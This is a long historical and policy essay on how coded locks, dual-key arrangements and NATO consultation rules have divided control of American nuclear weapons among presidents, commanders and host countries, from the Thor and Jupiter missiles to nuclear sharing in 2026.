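Most of the gain in control went to the top of the American government. Before such locks existed, Knight-Boyle argues, a president who wanted to restrain an eager general could do little more than reserve the decision for himself and trust the general to obey. With a lock, the general needs a code that he does not have. Knight-Boyle also credits better communications and early warning, which let presidents take back authority they had lent to commanders. The locks gave the United States a real veto over an ally's pilot, but they gave the ally nothing in return. At the missile sites in Britain, Italy and Turkey, governments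 tried to divide control of the firing itself by requiring two keys.

### Submarines, British bombs and eight zeros

The US Navy kept PALs off its ballistic-missile submarines for decades. Foreign troops had no access to the missiles at sea, and thieves had very little chance of reaching them. Radio contact with a submerged boat was slow and unreliable, so a crew waiting for a code might never get it. The Navy relied instead on procedures that involved several officers and much of the crew. In principle, a crew acting together could have launched without a code from outside. Knight-Boyle says this ended in 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device for all submarine missiles. Her source is a Pentagon report from February 1995, when 1997 was still a planned date, but other accounts also give 1996 or 1997.

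Britain did not put PALs on its own weapons. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, which left service in 1998, had used a key like a bicycle lock's. British officers had resisted coded locks partly because the locks implied that officers might disobey orders. The crews of Britain's missile submarines can still launch without a code from shore. A British government therefore relies on its officers' discipline and on the number of people needed to fire, whereas an American president also has a technical barrier.

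A government that installs another country's lock has to trust the maker as well as the people who hold the codes. After 2001, American officials considered offering PAL technology to Pakistan but concluded that they could not legally do so. The Pakistanis, for their part, feared that the technology might contain a hidden "kill switch" that Washington could operate. The United States gave them helicopters, night-vision equipment and training instead, and Pakistan is thought to have developed its own lock.

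The most disputed episode concerns America's land-based missiles. Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover them, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles eventually got coded locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command set the code to eight zeros in every launch centre because it feared that crews would not have the right numbers when they needed them. By his account, crews had to confirm the zeros as part of the launch checklist, and this continued until 1977. If he was right, the locks did not effectively restrict launches until then, although they had been installed earlier.

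*Foreign Policy* reported in 2014 that the Air Force had denied this in a reply to the House Armed Services Committee, stating that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Nobody has ever launched a Minuteman in war, so the statement could be literally true even if every code was set to eight zeros. If the Air Force meant that it had never set the code that way, the two accounts contradict each other.

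Blair's account is believable because he was describing a routine he would have carried out himself on duty, and the motive he gave is the one Lemnitzer had explained to Congress. But it is one former officer's memory against an official denial, and a copy of the old checklist would be far better evidence than either. The routine would also have been technically easy. It would have been an extreme form of the fallback that Wiesner offered Kennedy, with the numbers released to everyone in advance. Inspecting only the hardware would not have revealed it, because every missile would still have had a working lock.

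### What a PAL cannot do

A correct code opens a PAL even if the order behind it is mad or unlawful. The lock would not have resolved Major Hering's question about the president's sanity, because a president who gives such an order can also release the codes, so the device restrains everyone except him. It also offers little protection against a false warning, since a president who believes a false report of an attack will release real codes.

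Withholding a PAL code cannot stop a bomb after the pilot has released it, or a missile after it has left its silo. Before then, custodians can relock a bomb that is still in their hands, and a commander can order a bomber to turn back, but that order depends on a working radio and an obedient crew.

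## Giving two governments a key: Thor and Jupiter missiles

Under a dual key, the host government also had a veto. Britain got this arrangement in 1958, when it agreed to host Thor, an American missile with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles.

The Thor missile could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil. In March 1957, a few months after the Suez crisis had damaged relations between the United States and Britain, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed in principle to base it in Britain. Sixty missiles went to 20 Royal Air Force (RAF) squadrons, three to each, at airfields from Yorkshire to Suffolk. Britain owned the missiles and would have fired them, while the United States kept custody of the warheads.

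### The agreement of February 1958

Macmillan described the plan to Parliament on 1 April 1957, in a statement reproduced in Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. Only British personnel could fire the rockets, he said, but the Americans would control the warheads and so have "negative control". He called it "absolutely untrue" that the president, and not the British government, would decide when to launch the missiles and at whom. As long as the warheads were American, he said, the decision would "remain a matter for the two Governments".

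This was a fair description of two vetoes, though nobody had yet worked out how they would operate. A dual-key procedure first appeared in a draft of January 1958. By then the Labour opposition was attacking the government over its lack of control of American nuclear operations in Britain. According to Twigge and Scott, in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, the government asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any Thors later placed on American bases. The word "appear" suggests that reassuring British voters mattered as much as the veto itself. (The phrase comes from an American diplomatic message, so it may be unkind.)

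The United States also insisted on mentioning Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Macmillan accepted this but adjusted the wording. The agreement, signed on 22 February 1958, made launching "a matter for joint decision by the two governments", which would consider the circumstances at the time and have regard to Article 5. Britain remained free to refuse a launch if the Soviet Union attacked another ally, though the reference to Article 5 probably made refusing more awkward.

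### A joint decision by telephone

The February agreement did not explain how two governments would make a joint decision with missiles on the way. Officials led by Robert Murphy for the United States and Sir Patrick Dean for Britain worked out a procedure in the United States and United Kingdom Governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), usually called the Murphy–Dean report. The president and the prime minister would "speak personally with each other". If they agreed to attack, each would authorise his own country's military chiefs to carry out their war plans.

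The procedure covered two kinds of warning. Strategic warning was intelligence that the Soviet Union intended to attack, received early enough to prepare. Tactical warning meant that an attack was imminent or had begun. On tactical warning, the US Strategic Air Command could send its alert bombers towards their targets before the two leaders had spoken, because the crews would turn back at a set line unless they received further orders. However, nobody could recall a Thor after launch. A senior RAF officer reasoned in 1959 that the decision to launch the missiles and the decision not to recall the bombers were "one and the same".

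The procedure covered Thor missiles, American strategic bombers in Britain, and RAF bombers carrying certain nuclear weapons, presumably those supplied by the United States. It did not cover American forces elsewhere, and the United States kept the right to move its aircraft out of Britain. A British refusal could therefore block the launch of the 60 Thor missiles, but it could not prevent the United States from entering a nuclear war or using the same bombers from another country.

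The declassified text, many paragraphs of which are redacted, contains no rule for a disagreement or for a leader who cannot be reached. Thor hardly needed a rule for disagreement, because if either government sent no order, its officer would not turn his key and the missile would not launch.

### Two keys in one countdown

Each squadron's launch crew consisted of an RAF launch control officer, a console operator, several technicians and one American authentication officer. The prime minister's orders came through RAF Bomber Command, and the president's came through Strategic Air Command and its 7th Air Division in Britain. Each officer waited for a coded message from his own government.

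The countdown took about 15 minutes. In Harrington Museum's account it had five phases:

1. The RAF officer turned his key to start the sequence, and the crew checked the equipment and targeting data.
2. The shelter rolled back and the missile rose upright.
3. Fuel and liquid oxygen flowed into the tanks.
4. The missile switched to its own power, and the American officer turned his key from "Peace" to "War", which armed the warhead.
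5. The engines started and the missile lifted off.

A former launch officer wrote to Twigge and Scott that the codes and the keys came in the last phase of the countdown. On either account the American officer acted late, so the American veto covered the launch but not most of the preparations for it. The RAF could begin the countdown alone, and could pause it with the missile upright, about eight minutes from launch, or with the missile fuelled, about two minutes from launch.

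The original plan would have given the United States much stronger control over the warheads by keeping them in storage until a crisis. Making a Thor ready would then have taken 57 hours if its warhead came from a central store, or 24 hours if it came from one of the main bases. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' strategic warning of a heavy attack. In May 1960 the two countries decided to fit the warheads to the missiles permanently, although the Pentagon had assured Congress that it would keep the two separate.

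After that decision, American custody depended on a key. A memorandum to the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, pointed out that this was absurd, because if holding one firing key gave the United States "exclusive custody" of the warhead, the ally could claim the same by holding the other. Members of Congress later made a similar complaint about the bombs on allied runways.

### How firm each key was

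The British veto was secure. Only one American took part in each launch, and Twigge and Scott think it "virtually inconceivable" that he could have fired the missile against the wishes of the British crew around him.

The American veto was weaker, for the same reason. The United States never fitted Thor with PALs. The American key normally stayed in a safe. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American lock. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault on every Thor. Another former launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

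Most of this evidence comes from letters that retired officers wrote decades later. It shows that the lock had faults and that the men at the sites thought about them, but not that a crew could have fired a Thor in October 1962, by which time the known problems seem to have been fixed. Twigge and Scott say only that it is "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis, and they found no suggestion that any crew considered it.

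Britain and the United States formally had equal rights over the Thor missiles, but Britain supplied nearly all the people at the launch site. To launch without the other government's consent, a determined British crew would have had to get past a lock and one American officer, while the Americans would have had to overpower an RAF squadron.

### Fifty-nine missiles made ready

The Cuban missile crisis tested the arrangement. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he announced a naval blockade on 22 October. By the last weekend of the crisis, 59 of the 60 Thors were about 15 minutes from launch, whereas normally about 39 were on standby, roughly 30 minutes from launch.

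At 11 a.m. on Saturday 27 October, Macmillan saw Sir Thomas Pike, the Chief of the Air Staff. Macmillan wanted Bomber Command ready to act if necessary, but he did not want it alerted or any preparations to be visible. Pike then told Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, to be on the alert and keep key staff at their stations. At 1 p.m. Cross put Bomber Command on Alert Condition 3, which he could do without asking a minister. Cross said he raised the missiles' readiness "simply by use of the telephone".

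The Air Ministry's records put the start of the alert later than Stewart Menaul, one of Cross's senior officers, did in his 1980 memoir. Menaul wrote that it began in the early hours of Saturday, which would mean the military acted before the prime minister had spoken to anyone. The records are better evidence than the memoir, which also gets other dates wrong. Twigge and Scott conclude that Cross stayed within his authority. But they cite no record of anyone telling Macmillan that nearly every Thor was ready to launch, and that readiness is hard to reconcile with his wish to avoid an alert.

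Cross does not seem to have consulted the Americans either. He recalled trying to telephone the Air Ministry and Strategic Air Command during the crisis and getting no answer. The 7th Air Division, which reported to Strategic Air Command, must have known about the Thors, since its officers held the second keys. Yet the political scientist Scott Sagan found no sign that senior leaders in Washington knew that British nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Kennedy received reports on the readiness of the American missiles in Turkey, but not on the Thors.

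This happened while American leaders saw the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that Moscow might fire them. A Soviet analyst could have drawn the same conclusion about the Thors, especially if crews had raised some upright, as disputed evidence suggests. Under the dual key, both governments had to agree before a missile was launched, but one government could make the missiles look as if they were about to be launched without the other's agreement.

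On 26 October Macmillan asked Kennedy whether it would help Khrushchev save face if Britain immobilised the Thors, under United Nations supervision, while the powers negotiated. Kennedy promised to have the idea examined but worried about "too many dismantlings". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later told London that he thought the proposal "not yet right", and Britain never made the offer. Macmillan could physically keep the missiles on the ground, but he would not offer to do so as part of a deal unless Washington agreed.

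His advisers, the British chiefs of staff, expected to hear before the United States attacked Cuba, but thought this "might take the form of information rather than consultation".

### Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

In December 1957, NATO's leaders approved a wider deployment of American missiles in Europe. Most allies then declined to host them. Italy took 30 Jupiters, which were similar to Thor, and Turkey took 15.

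| | Thor in Britain | Jupiter in Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the missiles | Britain | Turkey |
| Custody of the warheads | United States | United States |
| Chain of command | Separate British and American commands | NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general |
| Consent needed to fire | Both governments | Both governments |
| Crews | RAF, with one American officer per launch | American and Turkish |
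| Who decided to remove them | The British government, in July 1962 | President Kennedy, in October 1962 |

Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the Turkish arrangement a dual veto "in principle", but doubts that American troops could have stopped the Turkish government, or panicky Turkish soldiers, from launching alone. It is also unclear whether Turkey had an actual key. Criss (1997), in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*, writes that Turkish personnel would not have worked on a "double-key basis", whereas an Italian government paper from early 1963 describes Italy's arrangement as dual-key.

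The timing of the handover may explain part of the difference. The missiles in Turkey became operational at five launch positions between November 1961 and March 1962, while Turkish crews were still training. The Turkish Air Force took over the first position on 19 October 1962, three days before Kennedy announced the blockade. Americans presumably still ran the other four during the crisis. If so, the Turkish government's right to refuse a launch from those four positions depended on the United States keeping its word.

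Some American officials had wanted a slow handover. In 1959 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, said that if people worried about Turkey misusing the missiles, "we could drag out indefinitely" the arrangements that kept Americans at the sites. Henry Owen, a State Department planner, feared the deployment would give Turkey lasting power to start a general war "in haste or error". In 1961 Chester Bowles, the department's second-ranking official, asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to make sure that Turkey could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was applying "the best feasible methods of control", according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

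### Kennedy's order to disable the missiles

Kennedy was not satisfied with those controls, and at first he worried more about the Americans than the Turks. If the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might strike the Jupiters in response, and the American officers there might think a general war had begun and fire. He told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs send new orders forbidding the officers to fire in that case.

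On 22 October, Nitze reported that the Chiefs objected because they thought the standing instructions already required a presidential order and a new message would weaken those instructions. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* recounts that Nitze then said the Chiefs believed a Soviet strike on NATO would require the immediate execution of the European Defense Plan. Kennedy asked what that was, and Nitze answered, "Which is nuclear war". Kennedy told him to send the order anyway.

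Within an hour, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, cabled NATO's commander that nobody was to fire the Jupiters in Turkey or Italy without the president's specific authorisation, even after a nuclear attack. If anyone tried, the American custodians were to destroy the weapons or make them inoperable.

The first half of that order guarded against American officers who might follow the war plan without waiting for the president. The second half covered anyone, including the host's troops, and Kennedy would have had little need for it if he had fully trusted the American key to prevent an unauthorized launch.

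The order also exposed a limit of the host's key. Turkey owned the missiles and could refuse to fire them, but it needed Washington's agreement to use them in its own defence, even if Soviet bombs were falling on the launch sites. A 2-of-2 rule gives each party a veto but doesn't let either force the other to act.

### The host as a target

The right to refuse gave the host little protection from attack. The Jupiters stood in fixed, unprotected positions, and a sniper's bullet could have disabled one. In February 1961 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy warned that the Soviet Union could logically be expected to destroy them in its first strike, and argued against starting construction in Turkey. Britain's defence minister justified Thor's withdrawal in 1962 partly by saying it could never be a satisfactory weapon for striking back after an attack.

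Soviet planners could not know whether Ankara or London would consent to a launch. Even a government that sincerely promised to refuse might have changed its mind under pressure, so a planner who feared the missiles had reason to destroy them all at the start of a war. A veto takes effect only when someone asks for a launch, and by then the host might already have been attacked.

Turkish governments accepted this risk with little public debate. Criss found that the press called the missiles "rockets" and rarely used the word "nuclear". Sezai Orkunt, a naval officer at the Turkish defence attaché's office in Washington, recalled that he and his colleagues had sent home many reports on the deployment's dangers. When he later became director of military intelligence, he could not find any of them in the files. The project's code name was Ibrahim II, a joke about an Ottoman sultan with a reputation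 for madness.

The Turkish government still wanted the Jupiters. It believed that Turkey was a Soviet target with or without them, valued them as visible proof that the United States would defend the country, and hoped they would keep American aid flowing. When American officials proposed replacing them with Polaris missile submarines in 1961, the Turkish foreign minister objected strongly.

*Turkish–American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1957–63* (Seydi, 2010) reports that on 27 October, during the crisis, Kennedy instructed his ambassador in Ankara, Raymond Hare, to warn Turkey that American military action against Cuba might bring an immediate Soviet reprisal. Turkey could not have prevented this by refusing to launch the missiles, because the American action in Cuba would have been the provocation.

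### A bargain without the hosts

Kennedy's message to Turkey also promised that the United States would make no bargain without Turkish agreement. That same day, his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey. The National Security Archive summarises the deal as a Soviet withdrawal from Cuba in exchange for an American pledge not to invade the island and the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey within four or five months. The two men did not discuss the Jupiters in Italy, but the United States removed those too, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous.

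Hare advised Washington on 26 October that Turks would deeply resent a trade made without consulting them, but he reluctantly mentioned a secret agreement with Moscow as one option. The administration then kept the deal secret from nearly everyone. According to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, Kennedy even misled his predecessors, telling Truman that he had rejected the Soviet demand about Turkey.

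On 29 October the Turkish government thanked Kennedy for refusing to bargain over its missiles, and American officials assured it again that there had been no deal. McNamara later told the Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, that the United States had refused even to discuss with the Soviets whether the Jupiters were comparable to the missiles in Cuba. He presented the withdrawal as a favour that would replace dangerous and obsolete weapons with Polaris submarines. Sancar answered that the real problem was Turkey's confidence in its ally.

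The host countries still had some say in the withdrawal. The United States wanted formal agreements with both, and the Turkish military could cause delays. To win it over, Washington dropped a planned cut in military aid, raising the level from $120 million to as much as $150 million, and offered early delivery of fighter-bombers. Turkey might have asked for much more if it had known that Kennedy had already promised Khrushchev to remove the missiles and given him a rough deadline.

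NATO as a body had even less influence. Its council technically had to approve the removal, but Kennedy's staff preferred the word "endorsement" (Nash 1997, *The Other Missiles of October*). Some members first learned of the Italian withdrawal from the press. When the council met in February 1963, it concluded that the decision was already settled and needed no approval.

Nash judges that the United States went behind the backs of minor allies and "bartered away part of that security" for the sake of its own. He concedes that the hosts also gained, because they lost a weapon that invited attack and received other arms, and the submarines were far more likely to survive a Soviet strike. Criss is harsher on Kennedy's failure to consult İsmet İnönü, the Turkish prime minister, who had kept his country out of the Second World War. She thinks İnönü might have offered to give up the missiles if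 Kennedy had confided in him early enough. That is a guess, and Turkey's public rejection of Khrushchev's proposal counts against it, but nobody in Washington tried to find out. In 1970 İnönü told parliament that Turkey had learned in 1963 of an American deal with the Soviet Union, though it remains unclear how.

Italy and Turkey understood that they were losing a share of control along with the missiles. The Italian paper of early 1963 warned that the country would lose its "current particular status", and suggested mixed American and Italian crews on the submarines so that firing would still need both governments' consent. Sancar wanted Turks aboard too. Washington refused, and instead gave Italian and Turkish officers a role in choosing targets at NATO's headquarters. American teams and their hosts took down the last Jupiters in late April 1963. The submarines that replaced them had entirely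 American crews, and neither Italy nor Turkey had a key to their missiles.

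## Judging how much veto a host country has under NATO nuclear sharing

The United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Italy and Turkey in 1963, but American nuclear bombs have stayed at airfields in both countries. Under NATO nuclear sharing, the United States stores bombs at European air bases, and several allies train their own pilots to drop them. The bombs have no second key, so whether a host has a veto depends on how "veto" is defined.

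A host country's veto could mean the power to keep its own aircraft and pilots on the ground, to stop American aircraft from attacking from its territory, or to have the bombs removed. The host can almost certainly ground its own pilots, but its power over American aircraft is doubtful. It can have the bombs removed, but probably not quickly enough to help in a crisis.

### The bombs and bases in 2026

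*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), an annual count in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimates that about 100 American B61 bombs are in Europe. EurAsian Times' *Nuclear Armageddon!* quotes Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, saying that the newest version, the B61-12, was "fully forward deployed". William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official, describes the bases in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing* (2026).

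| Base | Aircraft for the mission | Crews |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | F-16 | Belgian |
| Büchel, Germany | Tornado | German |
| Volkel, Netherlands | F-35A | Dutch |
| Ghedi, Italy | Tornado and F-35A | Italian |
| Aviano, Italy | F-16 | American |
| Lakenheath, Britain (bombs reported) | F-15E and F-35A | American |
| Incirlik, Turkey | None based there | American, or possibly other allies, flying in |

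American units guard the bombs, and Americans hold the codes for their PALs. NATO's account of its nuclear policy, updated in May 2026, describes this as "absolute control and custody". Only the United States therefore has positive control, and any veto a host has must be negative control.

Lakenheath is the least certain entry. Johns and Kristensen (2025) write that American bombs had left Britain by 2008, when Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists disclosed the withdrawal. In *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, Alberque writes that the United States flew in an unknown number of B61-12s between 15 and 18 July 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* describes strong signs of a deployment but gives a reason to doubt that the bombs had arrived, which is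 that the base had no finished security perimeter like those at other nuclear bases. Satellite images showed builders fencing about ten aircraft shelters, while the budget provided for 22. The unfinished fence is only indirect evidence, since guards could protect a few shelters without one. By June 2026 the Associated Press was listing Britain as a host.

Britain also plans to buy at least 12 F-35As so that the RAF can carry American bombs, according to El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026). For now, it has no pilots of its own to withhold from a nuclear mission. Aviation Week's *UK Still Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* reported that in July 2026 the government was still working out the size of the fleet and how to refuel it in the air. *UK claims “expanding” F-35 fleet but no new fighters until 2030s* (Thomas, 2026) reported that no new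 F-35s of any kind would arrive this decade. In November a defence minister repeated the long-term goal of 138 F-35s but gave no dates for most of the orders, according to Karaiosifidis (2026) in the Greek magazine *Ptisi*.

More countries may join. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington was open to placing parts of its nuclear arsenal in additional countries. Poland and Lithuania then confirmed that they were in talks, though Poland denied any plan to host the weapons (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, 2026, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*). *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) cited an unnamed source who said an agreement was "not imminent". In August BlackSeaNews relayed a German press report that named Finland as another possible site. None of these reports describes an agreed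 deployment. Alberque thinks additional allies are more likely to prepare their F-35As to carry the bombs without storing any.

### What NATO says about approval

In February 2022 a NATO factsheet stated that a nuclear mission needs "explicit political approval" from the Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Majnemer (2025), in *A Nuclear Veto?*, reads this as a policy of consensus. Every NATO member except France belongs to the group, so on that reading 31 governments would have to agree, and any one of them, Luxembourg as much as Germany, could block a mission.

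The May 2026 account omits that sentence. It describes the group as a forum for "consultation and decision-making" in peacetime, crisis and conflict, and adds that allies keep "political control" at all times. The omission may be only an editorial choice, but neither document explains what would happen if the president authorised a strike and the group did not.

One way to reconcile the promise with American control is to read it as letting the allies decide only whether there is a *NATO* mission, so that the United States could still use its own bombs as a national act. It might then lose the help of allies that have agreed to support nuclear missions with refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. However, Majnemer points out that American forces could do these jobs themselves and that some allies might help without NATO's approval. She concludes that members with no bombs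 on their soil have few practical means of stopping the United States.

Kamp (2025), writing for the German Council on Foreign Relations, listed the approval procedure among questions that Europe's nuclear debate had largely ignored. In June 2026, ministers in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group promised to strengthen "nuclear planning capacity", but NATO's statement gives no details. A senior official told the UK Defence Journal, in *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*, that the aim was for allies to decide "at the speed of relevance". Deciding that quickly would be difficult if 31 governments must agree.

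### Consultation, "time and circumstances permitting"

The uncertainty is old and partly deliberate. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, uses declassified documents to show that NATO never settled during the Cold War how it would authorise nuclear use. A 1954 draft of its strategy would have given commanders full nuclear authority as soon as the allies went to war, but the final version didn't mention authority. By 1960 West Germany's most senior soldier, General Adolf Heusinger, believed that NATO's supreme commander needed the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body. Others thought American commanders already had permission to use nuclear weapons if the enemy attacked them.

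In May 1962 NATO's ministers met in Athens and adopted guidelines that distinguished three cases.

| Soviet action | What the allies could expect |
|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on NATO | "Extremely limited" possibilities for consultation |
| Large-scale conventional attack | Consultation "anticipated" |
| More limited or ambiguous aggression that conventional forces could not hold | Prior consultation in the Council |

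The guidelines thus provided for the most consultation where the fighting was most limited. They also required consultation only "time and circumstances permitting". A 1985 report to the US Senate concluded that this condition made consultation optional, and that the chain of command could release weapons without consultation.

The ministers had not agreed on a procedure either. Two months after Athens, General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that nobody had officially defined how the Council would decide. Taylor also distinguished releasing the weapons, which the president would do, from deciding to use them. It was unclear whether NATO's supreme commander could act once he had the release. When asked during a 1966 exercise, General Lemnitzer, who then held that post, said he put requests for limited nuclear strikes on the secretary general's desk.

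NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, after plans for a jointly owned nuclear force had failed. Seven defence ministers attended its first meeting in Washington the following April. According to NATO, the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, while other allies took turns in the remaining three. The group gave allies a regular part in shaping nuclear policy. But Michaels finds that it handled peacetime planning, and that wartime consultation would have gone through the Council or the Defence Planning Committee, which met without France. The 2022 factsheet therefore gave the group a wartime role it had lacked when the danger seemed greatest.

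West Germany had more reason than most to want a say, since a limited nuclear war would probably have begun on its territory. In 1967 Bonn asked Washington for immediate notice of any request to use nuclear weapons on or from German soil, and for joint consultations before their release. It also wanted to confirm any such use by German forces under NATO command. The two governments reached an understanding in 1968, which Majnemer describes as a limited consultation agreement. (Many of the documents are in a National Security Archive collection called *Consultation Is Presidential Business*.)

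West German officials saw drawbacks in having the strongest possible veto. They feared that a slow decision would let the fighting destroy the interior of the country, and that "several fingers on the safety catch" would make the nuclear threat less believable. Leaving the decision to Washington had advantages for them, provided that Washington consulted them first. In 1971 West Germany accepted a similar promise from Britain, whose prime minister had to consult the chancellor before releasing British weapons stored in Germany but did not need his agreement.

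In 1968, NATO agreed to give "special weight" to three kinds of country: those on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, those that supplied the warheads, and those that supplied the aircraft or missiles. A host country could qualify through both its territory and its aircraft or missiles, but the United States also qualified as the supplier of warheads. The allies never defined how many votes this special weight was worth.

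Later that year, the secretary general asked members who could start a consultation and who would make the final decision. The United States deliberately did not reply. British and Canadian representatives suggested letting the Council veto a strike after the president had released the weapons. American officials objected that an enemy might then try to paralyse NATO by destroying a single channel of communication. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting that consultation "does not have as an objective the development of a collective view". Its purpose was to let the nuclear powers hear the other members' views.

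Even this limited consultation was slow. In exercises, messages took so long to reach national capitals that commanders had to send a warning before each formal request. Consultation could also alert the enemy. In 1983 the KGB told some of its station chiefs to look for signs of preparations for a nuclear attack, and described NATO's consultation procedure to them fairly accurately.

### Keeping the host's own pilots on the ground

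A host country does not need a formal vote to refuse a nuclear mission. If the US president authorises a strike, the Belgian, Dutch, German or Italian government can order its own crews to stand down. Majnemer calls this a "practical veto".

It covers roughly half of the bombs. The estimates she cites put 20–30 at Aviano and another 20–30 at Incirlik, all for delivery by American aircraft. That leaves 40–60 of the roughly 100 bombs for allied crews, before counting any at Lakenheath.

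The veto works only if the host government hears about the mission in time and its pilots follow its orders. Europeans worried about both conditions during the Cold War, because NATO's supreme commander, an American general, might have ordered allied units to use nuclear weapons before their own governments had approved. Bonn asked to confirm any use by German forces, which would have prevented this. A host today needs reliable communication with its own squadron and standing orders that forbid take-off without national approval.

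There is some reason to think hosts would refuse. Majnemer notes that they all lie away from NATO's front line, so they may fear escalation more than a Russian advance. She cites a survey in which most German and Dutch respondents opposed nuclear use even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Danish officials were already worried in the mid-1950s that voters would demand a refusal if they learned that Denmark could influence the decision. Still, peacetime survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do after an attack.

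A refusal also stops only the host's aircraft. The United States could withhold the bombs from the host's crews and send American aircraft to collect them, or fly them to another country. If more allies prepare their F-35As for the mission, as Alberque expects, the supreme commander will have more alternatives. Alberque counts about 213 F-35As that the current hosts have or plan to buy, including Britain's 12, and estimates that other allies could bring the total to 600–650. Each new participant would gain the right to ground its own aircraft, but any single refusal would matter less.

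### Stopping American aircraft

Italy has the strongest known promise of a veto. In 1962 it obtained an agreement that the decision to use American weapons stored there would be taken "only in agreement with" both governments. American officials had offered vaguer language about following NATO procedures, but gave way when the Italians were not satisfied. The text covers all American nuclear weapons stored in Italy, so if it is still in force, it should apply to the bombs at Aviano.

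But the Jupiters were the only weapons in Italy with a physical dual key. At Aviano the bombs, codes, aircraft and crews are all American, so no lock would stop a US president who broke the agreement.

Canada's experience shows how exceptions can weaken a promise of joint control. In January 1963 Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, told Canadians that the Americans would control the trigger, while Canada would keep its own finger on "the safety catch". Later that year, as prime minister, he signed an agreement that required both governments to authorise use, with consultation "where practical". In 1965 the two governments listed emergencies, including a Soviet attack on North America, in which the commander of North American air defence could use the weapons without Canada's approval. The weapons in Canada were meant to shoot down Soviet bombers, so the exception covered much of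 their intended use.

In 1965 Britain and the United States extended their Thor-era joint-decision procedure to forces in Britain and its waters that were intended for any NATO commander. They updated the procedures in May 1983. If the understanding still applies to the aircraft at Lakenheath, Britain has a promise of joint decision but no British pilots in the cockpit to enforce it.

The terms for several other hosts remain secret, and some Cold War hosts were apparently promised nothing. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) describes a Kennedy-era document about which governments Washington had to consult. The document also covers American deployments in countries whose governments Washington thought it did not have to consult. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, Eisenhower's instructions to the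 American commander in Europe referred to understandings with the host government, "if any".

A host could also try physical obstruction, by closing its airspace or blocking the movement of American aircraft and personnel. Turkey is probably in the best position to do this because it does not let the United States permanently station combat aircraft at Incirlik. American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs, which would give the Turkish government a chance to refuse them entry. At Aviano and Lakenheath the aircraft are already at the base, so the Italian or British government might have to order its own troops to block an ally's runway, perhaps with only minutes to decide. Majnemer thinks it is unclear whether any host would be willing or able to do that.

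### Having the bombs removed

The United States began moving nuclear weapons into Europe in the 1950s without much concern for the host countries' consent. Alberque explains that the United States treated existing agreements on stationing troops as sufficient. It later negotiated more specific ones. A new host would now need an agreement on military nuclear cooperation, which goes to Congress, and a stockpile agreement that covers custody, security, release and costs. If the host's own aircraft would carry the bombs, it would also need a third agreement between the two air forces.

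A government that must consent to storage can presumably withdraw its consent, though secret terms may require notice or set other conditions. American nuclear weapons left Canada in 1984, Greece in 2001 and Britain by 2008. These departures are poor evidence that a host could force the weapons out against American wishes, because the United States may have been willing to remove them.

Public opposition to hosting US nuclear bombs has been high in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands since the end of the Cold War, but none of the three governments has stopped hosting them. Majnemer attributes this partly to the issue's low profile, which let politicians quietly defer to Poland and the Baltic states, whose governments wanted the bombs to stay. For these hosts, the main obstacle to removal seems to be how other allies would react.

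Turkey made a different choice in 1995, when it gave up the delivery role but kept the bombs on its territory. It can no longer prevent their use by ordering its own pilots not to fly, which is the most reliable veto a host can have. Another host that finds nuclear missions distasteful might make the same choice without noticing that it was giving up this veto.

### Real negative control, or only influence?

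Nuclear sharing can be read as giving host countries the power to block the use of part of the nuclear force, because four governments supply aircraft and crews that the United States cannot quickly replace, and at least Italy and Britain have obtained promises of joint decision. It can also be read as giving allies influence over plans but no assured say in a crisis, because the United States has kept the codes, resisted binding procedures and reserved the right to act when time is short.

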